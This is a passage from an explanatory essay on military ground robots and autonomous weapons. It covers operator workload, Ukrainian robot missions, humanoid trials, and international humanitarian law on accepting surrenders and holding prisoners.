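| 4 | 36 minutes | 68 seconds |
| 6 | 54 minutes | 6 minutes 45 seconds |
| 8 | 72 minutes | Grows without limit |

These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and a real attack would be worse because the requests would come close together. Even in the easiest row, a figure crossing the footbridge could be gone before the operator looked. To keep up, the operator has to spend less time on each request. At 20 seconds each, even eight requests per robot take only 16 minutes an hour, so on paper the operator is comfortably in control again.

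Checking suffers when operators accept a machine's output because they assume it is right, a habit called automation bias. Deveraux lists long use, a good past record and the culture of the organisation among the things that can encourage it. A good record is especially misleading. If 99 of every 100 requests are correct, an operator who handles 24 an hour will meet a false one about every four hours, so approving everything will look like sound judgment for most of the shift.

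Israel's Lavender system, software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, is the best-known reported example of hurried approval in war. It supported decisions about strikes, but it was not a ground robot and did not fire weapons. +972 Magazine and Local Call published the original report in April 2024, relying on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, and the Israeli army disputed it. According to the Lieber Institute's summary of the reporting, the system generated tens of thousands of potential targets early in the war, operators often spent about twenty seconds on each, and the error rate was about 10 percent.

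If those figures are right, one person could approve a thousand targets in under six hours, and about a hundred would be mistakes unless the reviews caught them. The procedure would still count as having a human in the loop, because a human approved each strike. Officers' recollections are not an experiment, so they cannot show how many mistakes the reviewers caught, or how many more they would have caught with 90 seconds each. They also don't fully apply to the footbridge, where the operator is judging a live picture rather than an intelligence file.

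An army could measure this for its own robots by slipping known false targets into an operator's shift, varying the number of robots and the time per request, and counting the wrong approvals. The results would give a commander a defensible limit on how many robots one person may supervise. The directive already requires realistic testing for every weapon it covers, but a robot that waits for an operator to select each target is exempt from the senior review. If the operator approves a request every twenty seconds, the human judgment that justifies this exemption may barely exist.

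### Judgment before the robot sets out

Deveraux would deal with this by moving most human judgment to an earlier stage. People design a weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it, so in this view a human is always in the loop. In the monograph, Deveraux criticizes the directive for using "appropriate" nearly two dozen times without telling commanders what to do before activating an autonomous weapon, and proposes guidance on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

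At the footbridge, certification would mean that the mission's planners had passed a course with simulated missions, as the Army's fire observers do now. A published order would state who had authority to activate the robot. Deveraux would let battalions or brigades release the less controversial weapons but would reserve those that operate deep in enemy territory for a division or joint task force. The restrictions would come from a planning checklist covering the area, the permitted targets, how long the robot may run without human contact, and the reason for using autonomy, such as expected jamming. Accountability would mostly mean investigating any unintended engagement and sharing the lessons, perhaps through a database like the one for aviation accidents.

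Deveraux argues that if certified staff did all this for a lawful attack, they would have exercised the appropriate level of judgment, and nobody would need to approve each shot. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, similarly holds that it is enough that a person deliberately decided to make a lawful attack and that the weapon's use follows directly from that decision.

The proposal has several advantages. It puts the hard thinking where there is time for it, and a commander could check whether the staff had done each task, whereas nobody can check whether they had met a standard as vague as "appropriate". It also reflects how limits have mattered in the past. The Air Force and Army developed and successfully tested a small munition that could search an area for its own targets, but the department never fielded it. Work attributes this to leaders' fear of unintended engagements,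 especially as the search area or mission length grew.

The claim that a human is always in the loop is much less useful. Deveraux wants to define the loop so broadly that no weapon could be outside human control, and treats mines as a precedent. Because every weapon would meet that standard, it could not help anyone choose between them. It would also put the robot at the footbridge, which waits for an operator, in the same category as a mine under the planks.

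Planning also cannot account for the soldier who drops his rifle at 3:10. Deveraux's examples mostly involve air defences, rocket launchers, supply convoys and armoured vehicles, and Deveraux expects the first such weapons to stay well away from civilians and friendly troops. A careful plan may well supply most of the judgment needed against a tank column in open country, but it supplies much less against people on foot, who can surrender, fall wounded or turn out to be villagers.

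### The reported test near Chasiv Yar

Ukrainian forces may already have tested aerial drones that operated without human control after launch. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a June 2026 New Scientist report by Matthew Sparkes about a battlefield test two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and reportedly killed two Russian soldiers.

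The evidence that fully autonomous drones have killed in Ukraine is thin. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) attributes the claim to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and reports that the government in Kyiv has not confirmed it. The article places the test near Chasiv Yar, just west of Bakhmut. A developer has an interest in showing that the technology works, and the government has an interest in staying silent because, according to Tom's Hardware, Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of humans in the final stage of an attack. Officials at the press conference where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that talks about loosening the ban were under way.

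The story is plausible, because drones that finish an attack without a radio link are already common in Ukraine. But it comes from one person with a stake in the matter, and it would be difficult to check because weapons that work without a data link may leave no operator logs or video.

Small Wars Journal describes the test as a one-off. Tom's Hardware reports that one academic concluded the test must have shown that keeping humans in the loop is militarily more effective, but the Ukrainian ban would explain the lack of a repeat just as well.

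If the account is accurate, people exercised some judgment in choosing the place and time and switching the drones on. But "Destroy everything" did not restrict targets, so any medic, civilian or surrendering soldier in the area would have had no protection. The drones had reportedly cut their own communications link, so an operator who learned after launch that such people were present could not have called them back.

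## Which battlefield jobs do ground robots do, and what keeps them from the rest?

Most ground robots in Ukraine carry supplies. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) describes the vast majority of the missions in October 2026 as simple logistics runs. These runs don't require anyone to approve a shot or take orders from a machine. If a robot never arrives, the cause is probably a lost radio signal, bad ground or a Russian drone.

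### Ukraine's mission counts

In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. The Defence Ministry's monthly totals have climbed steeply since then. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline logistics* (2026) lists the totals for the first half of the year, and UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) gives the total for August.

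| Month in 2026 | Missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| March | 9,072 |
| June | 16,676 |
| August | 25,143 |
| October | 31,398 |

The growth is a response to first-person-view (FPV) drones, small attack drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. They have made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. RAND estimates that the danger zone is 20 kilometres deep.

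The totals should be read with care because units earn points for each successful mission, which they can spend on drones and other equipment, so they have a good reason to log every trip. The ministry wants robots to handle 100 percent of front-line logistics, but it counts trips rather than tonnes, and its totals do not show what share of any brigade's supplies goes by robot.

Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* cites a soldier whose unit sent one Termit robot out 18 times in a month. The robot was on the move for 88.5 hours in total, an average of nearly five hours a trip. If an operator steered it the whole way, those trips took more than two working weeks of operator time.

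### Seven jobs and their limits

| Job | What robots do now | What people do | What mainly sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Carry ammunition and food every day | Mostly drive remotely; software drives on some routes | Engineering: radio links, terrain, losses |
| Casualty evacuation | Carry a very small share of the wounded | Load the patient and drive remotely | Engineering, and patients' trust |
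| Mine clearance | Clear mines, and also lay them | Operate from a distance | Engineering |
| Reconnaissance | Watch roads and approaches | Decide what to do about a sighting | Engineering |
| Armed overwatch | Cover ground or other troops with a gun | Control the gun | Radio links; policy, if the robot is to fire by itself |
| Assault | Shell or blow up small positions | Steer the robots and watch from aerial drones | Engineering first, then policy |
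| Holding a position | Guard ground in rare cases | Control the gun, resupply and repair the robot | Engineering; law, once prisoners or civilians are involved |

Neither the rules on command nor the American directive on autonomous weapons bars a robot from any of these jobs if its operator decides when to shoot.

### Supply, and the robot that drives itself

Ukrainian units have started to use software to drive their ground robots. In autumn 2026 the Lava regiment of the National Guard sent a robot along a 20-kilometre supply route, and software drove 93 percent of it, according to *93% of route without operator*, a report from the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET. An operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* slightly overstates the robot's autonomy by describing a trip of nearly 20 kilometres "without human intervention".

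The regiment first sent another robot to scan the route with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and built a three-dimensional model from the scan. The supply robot then followed the model while its cameras detected the road, verges and obstacles. The operator could change the route and set a speed for each stretch. The regiment's robot commander, Andrii Kopach, calls the operator a "dispatcher" and wants one dispatcher to manage several robots at once.

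This method should work much better on a regular supply route than in an advance over unfamiliar ground, because a scanning robot has to get through first. A rival claim to the first such mission has similar limits. Novynarnia's *Бійці "Ахіллеса" випробували в бою наземні роботи зі штучним інтелектом* (2026) reported in early December that the manufacturer TENCORE and the Achilles brigade had tested AI navigation in late August on a combat mission with a 17-hour route. The developers were then still working on movement without an operator, a radio link or GPS.

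The biggest problem is the robot's link to its operator. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Defence Ministry, said in May that connectivity constrains ground robots more than hardware does. Tree lines, buildings and terrain interfere with the signal, and a robot that loses it cannot continue its mission. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but according to RAND's commentary, it limits the robot's range, and a blast or rough ground can cut it. More computing power on board would reduce the need for a link but make the robot more expensive.

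Price matters because armies often lose ground robots. The robots move slowly, mostly over open ground, and a platoon commander described weeks in which three or four were destroyed. UNIAN, citing the Associated Press, reports that a Ukrainian ground robot costs between about $1,000 and $64,000. By mid-May, units had received 1,028 robots worth $11.7 million through one military marketplace, or about $11,400 each. At that average, losing four a week costs around $45,000.

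Russia loses ground robots to drones too. Ukraine's Defence Ministry claims that its drone units destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and 23 November 2026, according to Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026). The ministry had specialists check video of each hit. A Russian drone commander told the state agency TASS that one division had destroyed more than 60 Ukrainian robots in November (*Battlegroup North eliminates over 60 Ukrainian ground robotic systems near Kharkov*).

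### The wounded, the minefield and the scout

Robots that carry ammunition to the front can also bring casualties back. *Khartiia Brigade successfully evacuates wounded soldier thanks to ground robot* (Hubina, 2025) reports that in May 2025 soldiers of the brigade loaded a wounded comrade onto a converted cargo robot, which travelled 12 kilometres and delivered the soldier to an evacuation team. *Over 7,000 missions in January*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that by early 2026 Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov was describing such evacuations as routine, whereas six months earlier they had been sporadic.

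Ground robots still carry out no more than 0.3 percent of medical evacuations, according to UA.News. The platoon commander quoted by UNIAN admits that some of the wounded, understandably, refuse to travel this way. A crate of shells can sit in a ditch for an hour while the operator tries to regain the signal, but a bleeding soldier may not survive the wait, and the robot carries no medic. The duty under IHL to collect and care for the wounded does not depend on having a human driver, so the obstacles here are medical and mechanical.

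Mine clearance suits robots better, since the main aim is to keep people away from the mines. The NEO-1, a Ukrainian mine-clearing machine, was among roughly 50 ground robots that the ministry approved in the first months of 2026, according to *Ministry of Defence has authorised deployment of 50 ground robots* (2026), another Censor.NET report. An officer still has to decide whether the cleared lane is safe enough for a squad, but that command decision hardly restricts what the robot can do in the minefield.

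Scouting robots also leave the next decision to people, though people may have less time to make it. A faster report is useful only if the person receiving it still has time to check it. In a British Army exercise in Kenya, two tracked Gereon robots watched approaches and supply routes ahead of the troops and sent what they found to ASGARD, the army's digital targeting network. New Atlas' *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* reports that the whole cycle, from sensing a target to acting on it, became ten times faster. That figure comes from the robots' maker, ARX Robotics, and the article doesn't give the cycle times before or after.

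### The position that robots captured

On 13 April 2026, Zelensky announced that, for the first time in the war, "an enemy position was taken exclusively by unmanned platforms". He said that the Russian soldiers surrendered and that Ukraine used no infantry and suffered no losses. The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) noted that he gave no exact details of the location or scale. He also did not say who operated the machines or identify them beyond "ground systems and drones". Euromaidan Press lists seven models used in the 22,000 missions, including the Ratel, the Termit and the Protector, but does not identify them as the machines that took the position.

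404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests that Zelensky may have meant an assault by Khartiia north of Kharkiv, which involved about 50 aerial drones and an unknown number of ground robots. Russian FPV drones attacked the ground robots, and one robot fired back with a machine gun. But the Wall Street Journal's account of that battle mentioned no prisoners, and a brigade spokesperson told the newspaper that the soldiers sent to secure the position found Russian bodies.

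An operation from July 2025 fits the description better. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian brigade stages first-ever successful robot-only offensive* (2025) describes how NC13, a ground robot unit of the 3rd Assault Brigade, attacked fortifications in the Kharkiv region that had withstood two earlier assaults. FPV drones and ground robots carrying explosives struck first. When another robot approached a wrecked dugout, the surviving Russians surrendered. Zelensky may have meant this operation, which was nine months old when he spoke, or a later one, which would not have been the first if the brigade's account is accurate.

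People were almost certainly steering the ground robots, as they still steer most ground robots, so "without infantry" means that no infantry took part in the assault. The National Guard claimed to have killed about ten Russians in another all-robot attack, near Kupiansk. *Ukraine Clears Russian Position Near Kupiansk Using Only Robots, Video* (Khomenko, 2026) quotes its statement that "dozens of Khartiia servicemen" worked on the attack shown in the footage, including planners, operators and mechanics.

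Ivan Stupak, a Ukrainian military analyst, told The Moscow Times that the robots had probably taken a small, secondary position, but thought the next one might be larger. RAND's commentary calls the capture a milestone but warns against reading too much into it. Infantry can climb, jump or wade past obstacles that stop wheels and tracks, and the commentary predicts that robots will have their greatest effect in support roles for the foreseeable future. Both judgments are from April, and the assaults have grown since.

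### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

In May a Ukrainian brigade attacked with three robots. One drew the defenders' attention while another delivered 300 kilograms of explosives to their shelter, according to Channel 24's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*. In July the 33rd regiment said its ground robots had killed every Russian soldier at a position without infantry help, as Gwara Media's *Ukrainian ground FPV drones launch assault at Russian position* (2026) reported.

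The largest attempt appears to have failed. Russian channels released footage of what they described as 28 Ukrainian ground robots attacking near Lyman, and a Ukrainian website dated the battle to 28 October. According to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026), 18 reportedly carried a pair of anti-tank launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosive charges. The Russians say they spotted the column and stopped it with FPV drones and aerial bombs. The Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November, and it is unclear whether Ukrainian infantry or aerial drones took part.

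Forces News' *Twenty-eight robots, but no soldiers* (2026) compares the robot force to a platoon. Such an attack may save little labour. If each robot had one operator, the assault needed 28 people at the controls, about as many as in an infantry platoon, plus drone pilots to watch from above and crews to load and repair the machines. These people are much less likely to die than infantry in an assault. Because a ground robot's camera sits low, its operator depends on the view from the air, and every extra robot adds to the radio traffic that the enemy can jam.

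Channel 24 reports that heavy six-rotor drones shorten the drive by carrying ground robots more than ten kilometres behind the Russian lines. Once set down, the robots are said to move autonomously towards their assigned targets, though other reporting on the same offensive describes them as remotely steered. If the robots do find their own way to a bunker that a person has chosen, they resemble a slow guided missile, and a person decides whom to attack before they land.

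### Why holding ground is harder

An assault on a trench can be over in an hour, but holding the trench requires staying there. Soldiers walked in to secure the ground after both of the earlier all-robot assaults whose details are known, Khartiia's and NC13's.

The Lowy Institute reports one exception, a robot with a machine gun that held a position for about 45 days. The example shows that an armed robot can deny ground to an enemy for weeks if people keep it supplied with power and ammunition. It is much weaker evidence that a robot can do everything a garrison does. A garrison also has to dig out collapsed shelters, search dugouts, take charge of prisoners and deal with villagers who return. Most current robots can't do the first two jobs, and the other two also raise legal questions.

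Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, is more confident. He has argued that units making full use of ground robots could cut their need for front-line infantry by up to 30 percent by the end of 2026, and eventually by up to 80 percent. His forecast covers soldiers in the trenches but leaves out the operators and mechanics who would replace some of them further back.

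### Humanoids at Quantico and in Ukraine

A machine with legs and hands might avoid some of these limits. Zambian Observer's *Ukraine begins testing humanoid combat robots from the US* repeats analyst Kateryna Bondar's remark to CNBC that stairwells, ladders and narrow corridors suit the human body. Armies are paying for research based on this idea, with modest results so far.

The U.S. Army's xTechHumanoid competition drew 103 written entries. Ten companies became finalists, and nine demonstrated their technology at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia, on 9 and 10 September 2026. Of the five winners Kent lists, ACES Group and Hydroplane work on power supplies, Ras Labs makes fingertip sensors, and Velocity Explorations writes command software. Only IHMC Robotics won with a complete humanoid, Alex, although the original rules, according to Hepburn, allowed prizes for two humanoids.

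Alex has some ballistic protection, joints that withstand impacts, and a mixture of AI and human control. Kent's official account does not include Alex's results at Quantico. According to the developer's figures in Channel 24's *Військові гуманоїди виходять із лабораторії*, Alex walks at more than 1.5 metres per second, has a battery life of over two hours and carries more than 15 kilograms. At 1.5 metres per second, it would cover about 11 kilometres in two hours, roughly half of the Lava regiment's supply route, with a load that a soldier could carry in a small rucksack. Power and energy are among the things the Army's partners in the competition plan to work on next.

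Foundation Future Industries, an American company, tried out a pair of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids in Ukraine early in 2026, mainly for moving cargo. *Startup linked to Trumpʼs son tests humanoid combat robots in Ukraine* (Kravchenko, 2026) reports that each had poor protection against water, could not operate for long by itself and could carry about 20 kilograms. The ground robot in the May assault delivered 15 times that load. RBC-Ukraine's *Роботи вже воюють в Україні* adds that an enemy could jam the control signal, or capture a robot and study its software.

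The company unveiled a successor, the MK2, in November. It claims the robot can carry 91 kilograms and withstand rain and dust. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reports that the tests in Ukraine showed that the earlier robot needed stronger joints, a longer running time and the ability to get up after a fall. Early production should begin in 2027, but the company ran short of cash in October and paid its staff late.

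Foundation says it supports military use of its Phantom robots if a human keeps the final decision on force. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, has also said the robots will need to make fully autonomous decisions in some time-critical situations. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but neither affected the robots' ability to carry boxes.

### China's plans

China has the industry to build humanoids in large numbers and accounted for about 95 percent of global shipments in 2025. In September 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and other documents on military humanoids, reprinted in full by The Indian Express as *From dance floor to war* (2026). Reuters found that research and purchasing had grown since 2025 but found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational unit.

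The most detailed plan comes from an August 2025 paper by researchers at the National University of Defense Technology. Six robots, which could be humanoids, robot dogs or vehicles, would join two assault teams and clear a building room by room alongside soldiers. The researchers assumed equipment that might be available in five to ten years. They did not specify the weapons, the rules of engagement or what the robots should do about civilians, so the paper shows little about how much authority they would give a machine.

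A July 2025 article in the Chinese military's newspaper discussed how a robot might receive authorisation to fire at a living target that a human had verified. The state arms company Norinco advertises its Fuxi humanoid for sentry duty and patrols, and offers remote control for it. One university competition included the idea of using humanoids for identity checks and discipline inspections at military bases. A robot that inspects soldiers comes closer to exercising authority over them than one that storms a building, although it could equally just be collecting evidence for an officer.

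The Taiwanese researcher Juo-Min Chou told Reuters that tracked, wheeled or four-legged robots would generally be cheaper than humanoids and easier to deploy in large numbers for simple scouting and supply. An army that can buy a usable cargo robot for the price of a second-hand car has little reason to use a humanoid to carry the same supplies.

### How much does the rule about human authority matter?

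The law bars ground robots from leading soldiers, but no ground robot described here is close to doing that anyway, for reasons unrelated to the law. If Ukraine allowed robots to give lawful orders, their supply runs, evacuations and work in minefields would not change. Such a law also would not have made the robots near Lyman harder targets for FPV drones.

Lifting Ukraine's reported ban on fully autonomous targeting of people would matter more, because an armed robot could then keep fighting after the enemy jammed its link. This would help most in assaults and in holding isolated positions. The robot would still get stuck, run out of ammunition and have trouble distinguishing soldiers from civilians. Solving the radio and terrain problems while keeping every rule in place would probably change far more, because robots could then carry most of the supplies and many more of the wounded, and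 operators could control armed robots almost anywhere.

Engineering and cost explain most of the present division of labour between soldiers and ground robots. Policy on the use of force explains part of it in armed roles, and the rule about who may give orders explains almost none of it. Earlier policy may also have caused some of the apparent engineering limits on armed robots. Manufacturers build what armies will buy, and an army that forbids robots to choose human targets gives them less reason to develop software that can do it well.

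## Can a robot accept a surrender or hold a prisoner?

Footage that DevDroid released on 27 January 2026 shows three Russian soldiers walking up to an armed ground robot with their hands raised. Al Jazeera's *What do Ukraine’s robot soldiers mean for the future of warfare?* reports that they crouch down "following the orders being blasted at them", but does not identify the speaker. Forsal attributes the commands to the robot's human operator, who may have spoken live or played a recording.

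A human operator appears to have steered the robot, a Droid TW-7.62. Litnarovych, in *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers*, describes it as remotely operated, and dev.ua's *Ukrainian NRK Droid TW-7.62 captured three Russians at once* credits the capture to its operator. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive* (2026) calls the same robot "autonomous", perhaps because it carries software that detects and tracks targets. That software may have followed the three men across the yard, but DevDroid did not claim that the software recognised their surrender or decided to hold fire.

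Other details are uncertain. Litnarovych's sources place the capture near Lyman, while RTÉ places it in Zaporizhzhia. Even DevDroid's head of research, Oleg Fedoryshyn, doesn't know everything that happened, because Ukrainian units don't share all their operational details with manufacturers. The Business Insider article *A Ukrainian arms maker was surprised to see Russian soldiers surrender* (2026) reports that Fedoryshyn suspects there were soldiers nearby and aerial drones overhead, although the robot appears alone in the video.

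### Other surrenders to machines

Soldiers have surrendered to remotely controlled machines since at least 1991, when Iraqi troops gave themselves up to an American drone. The U.S. Army lawyer Brian Jones recalls the episode in *Surrender as a Weapon* (2026), on the Lieber Institute's blog, Articles of War.

Ground robots had also captured soldiers before the January case, during a July 2025 assault in the Kharkiv region. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* (2026) identifies that assault as the one Zelensky announced the following April. In Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*, a Ukrainian soldier recalls that when the second robot approached the dugout, the Russians "very quickly put the sign out". Aerial drones then led the survivors to Ukrainian lines.

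Near Huliaipole, Russian soldiers surrendered to a machine gun without realising it was mounted on a robot. Ukrainian soldiers behind the robot took them captive, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026).

Surrenders to aerial drones are more common. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian drone units forced over 100 Russian soldiers to surrender this winter* describes operators watching and directing the men until ground forces could take custody. The title of ArmyInform's *They smoked us out and a drone ordered us to surrender* (2026) comes from a group of prisoners captured near Pokrovsk. But a voice from a drone can be a soldier's. In ArmyInform's *Our drone took prisoners* (2026), four Russians left a dugout while Ukrainian soldiers gave them instructions through a drone's loudspeaker. A Russian drone then struck the group, and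 only two survived.

Ground robots have also moved prisoners whom people had already captured. ArmyInform's *The Prisoner Even Thanks Us* (2026) describes how one brigade captured a Russian near Lyman and asked another to fetch him by robot, so that the first brigade could question him. Ukraine's security service used an armed DevDroid robot for a similar trip, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026).

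Even in the largest reported case, the Ukrainian counteroffensive with more than 250 claimed prisoners, people guarded the captives. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) describes a video in which Ukrainian soldiers march dozens of captives through a forest and make them hold a roll call. CNN could not verify the video or the claimed number of prisoners. Robots evidently help bring about surrenders, but none is known to have completed a capture by itself.

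### The duty to stop shooting

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, including a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". The soldier loses this protection by committing a hostile act or trying to escape. Killing a soldier who has surrendered is a war crime under the Rome Statute, as noted in a guide to the law of surrender by DCAF, a Geneva centre that studies the governance of armed forces.

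The law does not prescribe a particular signal for surrender. Buchan's *Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* proposes a three-part test: the soldiers must do something that clearly shows they have stopped fighting, the other side must reasonably be able to discern it, and the soldiers must submit unconditionally to their captor. The men in DevDroid's video did what the test required of them by raising their hands and lying down. Whether the other side could discern their offer to surrender would depend on the robot's camera and on whether anyone was watching the picture.

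The attacking side has the duty to stop the attack, whatever weapon it uses. Article 41 protects people who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so failing to notice something obvious does not excuse the attacker. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article that disputes the claim that autonomous weapons are inherently unlawful, argues that a machine cannot carry out an attack in the legal sense, because the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence and a machine only executes a process that people started. On this view, a robot's failure to see a white flag is a failure of the attacker's equipment, and the people who sent the robot still have to explain why they used it there.

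The same article points out that the law judges people on the information reasonably available to them, so nobody expects a pilot to see what an infantryman in the trench can see. On its own, this rule would reward an army for buying robots with poor cameras, but the article argues that a weapon's limitations also determine where and when a commander may use it. That should severely restrict the use of ground robots, because people have more time to surrender to them than to a shell, which may land after twenty seconds and give hardly anyone the chance. If a gun robot watches a path for three days, everyone on the path has time to surrender, and the robot's commander should expect someone to try.

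### Must somebody be there to take the prisoners?

Military manuals add a condition not found in Article 41. According to the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, an offer to surrender is valid only if the enemy can feasibly accept it. Lawyers have long argued about what this means for aircraft, whose crews can't land and take prisoners.

*The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023), by the military lawyers William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, describes two views on whether people can surrender to an aircraft. The strict view is that they cannot, because the crew cannot take them into custody. During the Iraq war, American helicopter pilots killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender, after receiving legal advice that nobody can surrender to an aircraft. The more common view is that whether surrender is feasible depends on the circumstances.

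Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte take the second view and apply it to Ukraine's aerial drones. The operator can see a soldier's raised hands, acknowledge them by moving the drone or speaking through it, and guide the soldier to a collection point. They compare the operator to a lone infantryman sent out to escort a group of Russians back. The drone need not be armed, since twenty soldiers could surrender to an unarmed medic.

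The argument that soldiers can surrender to a remotely operated ground robot is at least as strong as the argument for an aerial drone. The robot can wait beside the men for hours, which few aerial drones can do. It can't search or bandage them, but neither can an aerial drone, and the law does not specify how close the captor must be. If soldiers could never surrender to a machine, as the strict view holds, an army would gain a right to kill people who had stopped fighting just by replacing its infantry with robots, a result that Article 41 does not support.

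Under the American manual, a commander judging whether it is feasible to accept a surrender may consider whether anyone can take custody of the prisoners, but not whether guarding or feeding them afterwards would be inconvenient. A unit that sends only robots because it has no soldiers to spare should therefore plan how it will collect people who surrender.

An autonomous robot with nobody watching is a harder case, because no person is there to accept the surrender. A soldier who lies down in front of it has still clearly expressed an intention to surrender. According to Michael Cottier's commentary on the Rome Statute, quoted by the Case Matrix Network, the ban on attack is meant to cover the time between laying down arms and becoming a prisoner of war. The soldier therefore need not wait for a human captor to be protected from attack, even if only a human can take prisoners.

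### Who must look after a prisoner?

Article 12 of the Third Geneva Convention places prisoners of war in the hands of the enemy state, not of the individuals or units that captured them, so in law neither a robot nor a sergeant holds them. The Convention gives some tasks to officers and lets the state decide how to carry out others.

| Duty under the Third Geneva Convention | Does the text require a human? | What a machine could do |
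|---|---|---|
| Treat prisoners humanely (Article 13) | Not by name; the state is responsible | Bring water, or call for a medic |
| Evacuate them from danger as soon as possible (Article 19) | No | Guide or carry them |
| Give orders in a language they understand (Article 41) | No | Translate and speak |
| Take a prisoner's money only on proper authority (Article 18) | Yes, an officer must order it | Keep the register |
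| Decide doubtful claims to prisoner status (Article 5) | A "competent tribunal", not further defined | Find records |
| Run a prisoner-of-war camp (Article 39) | Yes, a responsible commissioned officer | Watch the fence |
| Impose disciplinary punishment (Article 96) | Yes, an officer with disciplinary powers | Record the alleged offence |

The Third Geneva Convention's clearest requirement for a human is in Article 39, which places every prisoner-of-war camp under the immediate authority of a responsible commissioned officer from the state's regular armed forces. The officer must have a copy of the Convention, make sure that the staff and guards know it, and be responsible for its application. A state could use cameras in the watchtowers and still comply, but it could not make a computer program the camp commandant.

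The Convention, reprinted in the Attorney General's Chambers' *Revised Laws of Saint Lucia* (2023), requires that a prisoner whose money is taken get a receipt with the name, rank and unit of the person who issued it. Software could print the receipt, but it has no rank to include.

Under Article 5, a captive whose prisoner-of-war status is in doubt keeps the Convention's protection until a competent tribunal decides. The Convention does not specify who must sit on the tribunal. The U.S. Army's 1997 regulation on prisoners called for three commissioned officers, but it does not bind other countries. A government that appointed an algorithm would have to argue that it was both "competent" and a "tribunal". The second would probably be harder to argue, since a tribunal normally hears the person whose case it decides.

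A machine could help most with translation. Article 41 of the Convention, which is unrelated to Article 41 of the Protocol, requires that orders to individual prisoners, as well as camp notices, be in a language the prisoners understand. A captor who shouts orders in Ukrainian at a conscript who speaks only Nepali has not complied, and a robot with translation software might do better.

Capture also changes the legal character of the robot's "stop". An enemy soldier may ignore it before capture, but under Article 82 a prisoner of war is subject to the orders in force in the captor's armed forces and can be punished for breaking them. The Convention does not list who may give a prisoner an order on the spot. But only a court or an officer with disciplinary powers can punish the prisoner, and either would have to decide whether a "stop" that no person chose to give was an order at all. A court-martial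 would face much the same question if one of the army's own soldiers disobeyed the robot.

The broadest duty is humane treatment, which under Article 13 includes protecting prisoners from public curiosity as well as violence. Robots make this harder because their cameras record every capture they take part in, and armies and manufacturers have obvious reasons to publish the footage. RTÉ describes the January footage as showing the soldiers' reaction on their faces, which DevDroid could easily have blurred.

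Transporting prisoners by robot looks compatible with the Convention. Article 20 requires conditions similar to those in which the captor moves its own troops, and Ukraine carries some of its own wounded by robot. But an armed robot is a lawful target for the prisoner's own side, so an officer should compare the risk of riding on it with the risk of walking the same route.

### Three soldiers and a lost link

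Suppose three soldiers come out of a cellar at 14:00 with their hands raised. An operator six kilometres away uses a gun robot's loudspeaker to tell them to lie down, and they obey. At 14:03 the enemy jams the link between the operator and the robot. It is eight degrees below zero, and the nearest friendly squad is an hour's walk away.

The three men remain protected from attack because their conduct has not changed. A robot that stops firing when it loses its link causes no legal difficulty here. But if the unit has set it to choose its own targets when the link fails, it might shoot a man for reaching into his coat. The safest design would let the operator lock the gun as soon as someone surrenders and keep it locked until a person releases it. One of the men could then pick up a rifle and wreck the robot, but in Fedoryshyn's words, they would "destroy some metal, and that's all".

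The operator also has to tell other friendly forces about the surrender, because a drone pilot who sees three enemy soldiers lying beside a motionless robot could easily mistake them for a team attacking it.

Whether the men are already prisoners of war depends on the earlier dispute. Under Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte's approach, they became prisoners when they submitted to the operator's directions, so the army already owes them food, shelter and medical care that the robot can't provide. Jones stresses that inconvenience does not remove such duties, though the requirement to evacuate prisoners "as soon as possible" allows for real danger on the route. Under the strict view, they become prisoners only when the squad arrives.

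At 14:25 one man gets up. If he walks towards his own lines, he is trying to escape and loses the Protocol's protection. But if he is already a prisoner, shooting him is an extreme measure under the Third Geneva Convention and requires a warning first, which the operator can no longer give. If he walks towards the robot's army, he is still surrendering. If he is only stamping his feet to keep warm, he has done nothing to lose protection. A motion sensor could not reliably tell these cases apart. The other two men keep their protection whatever he does.

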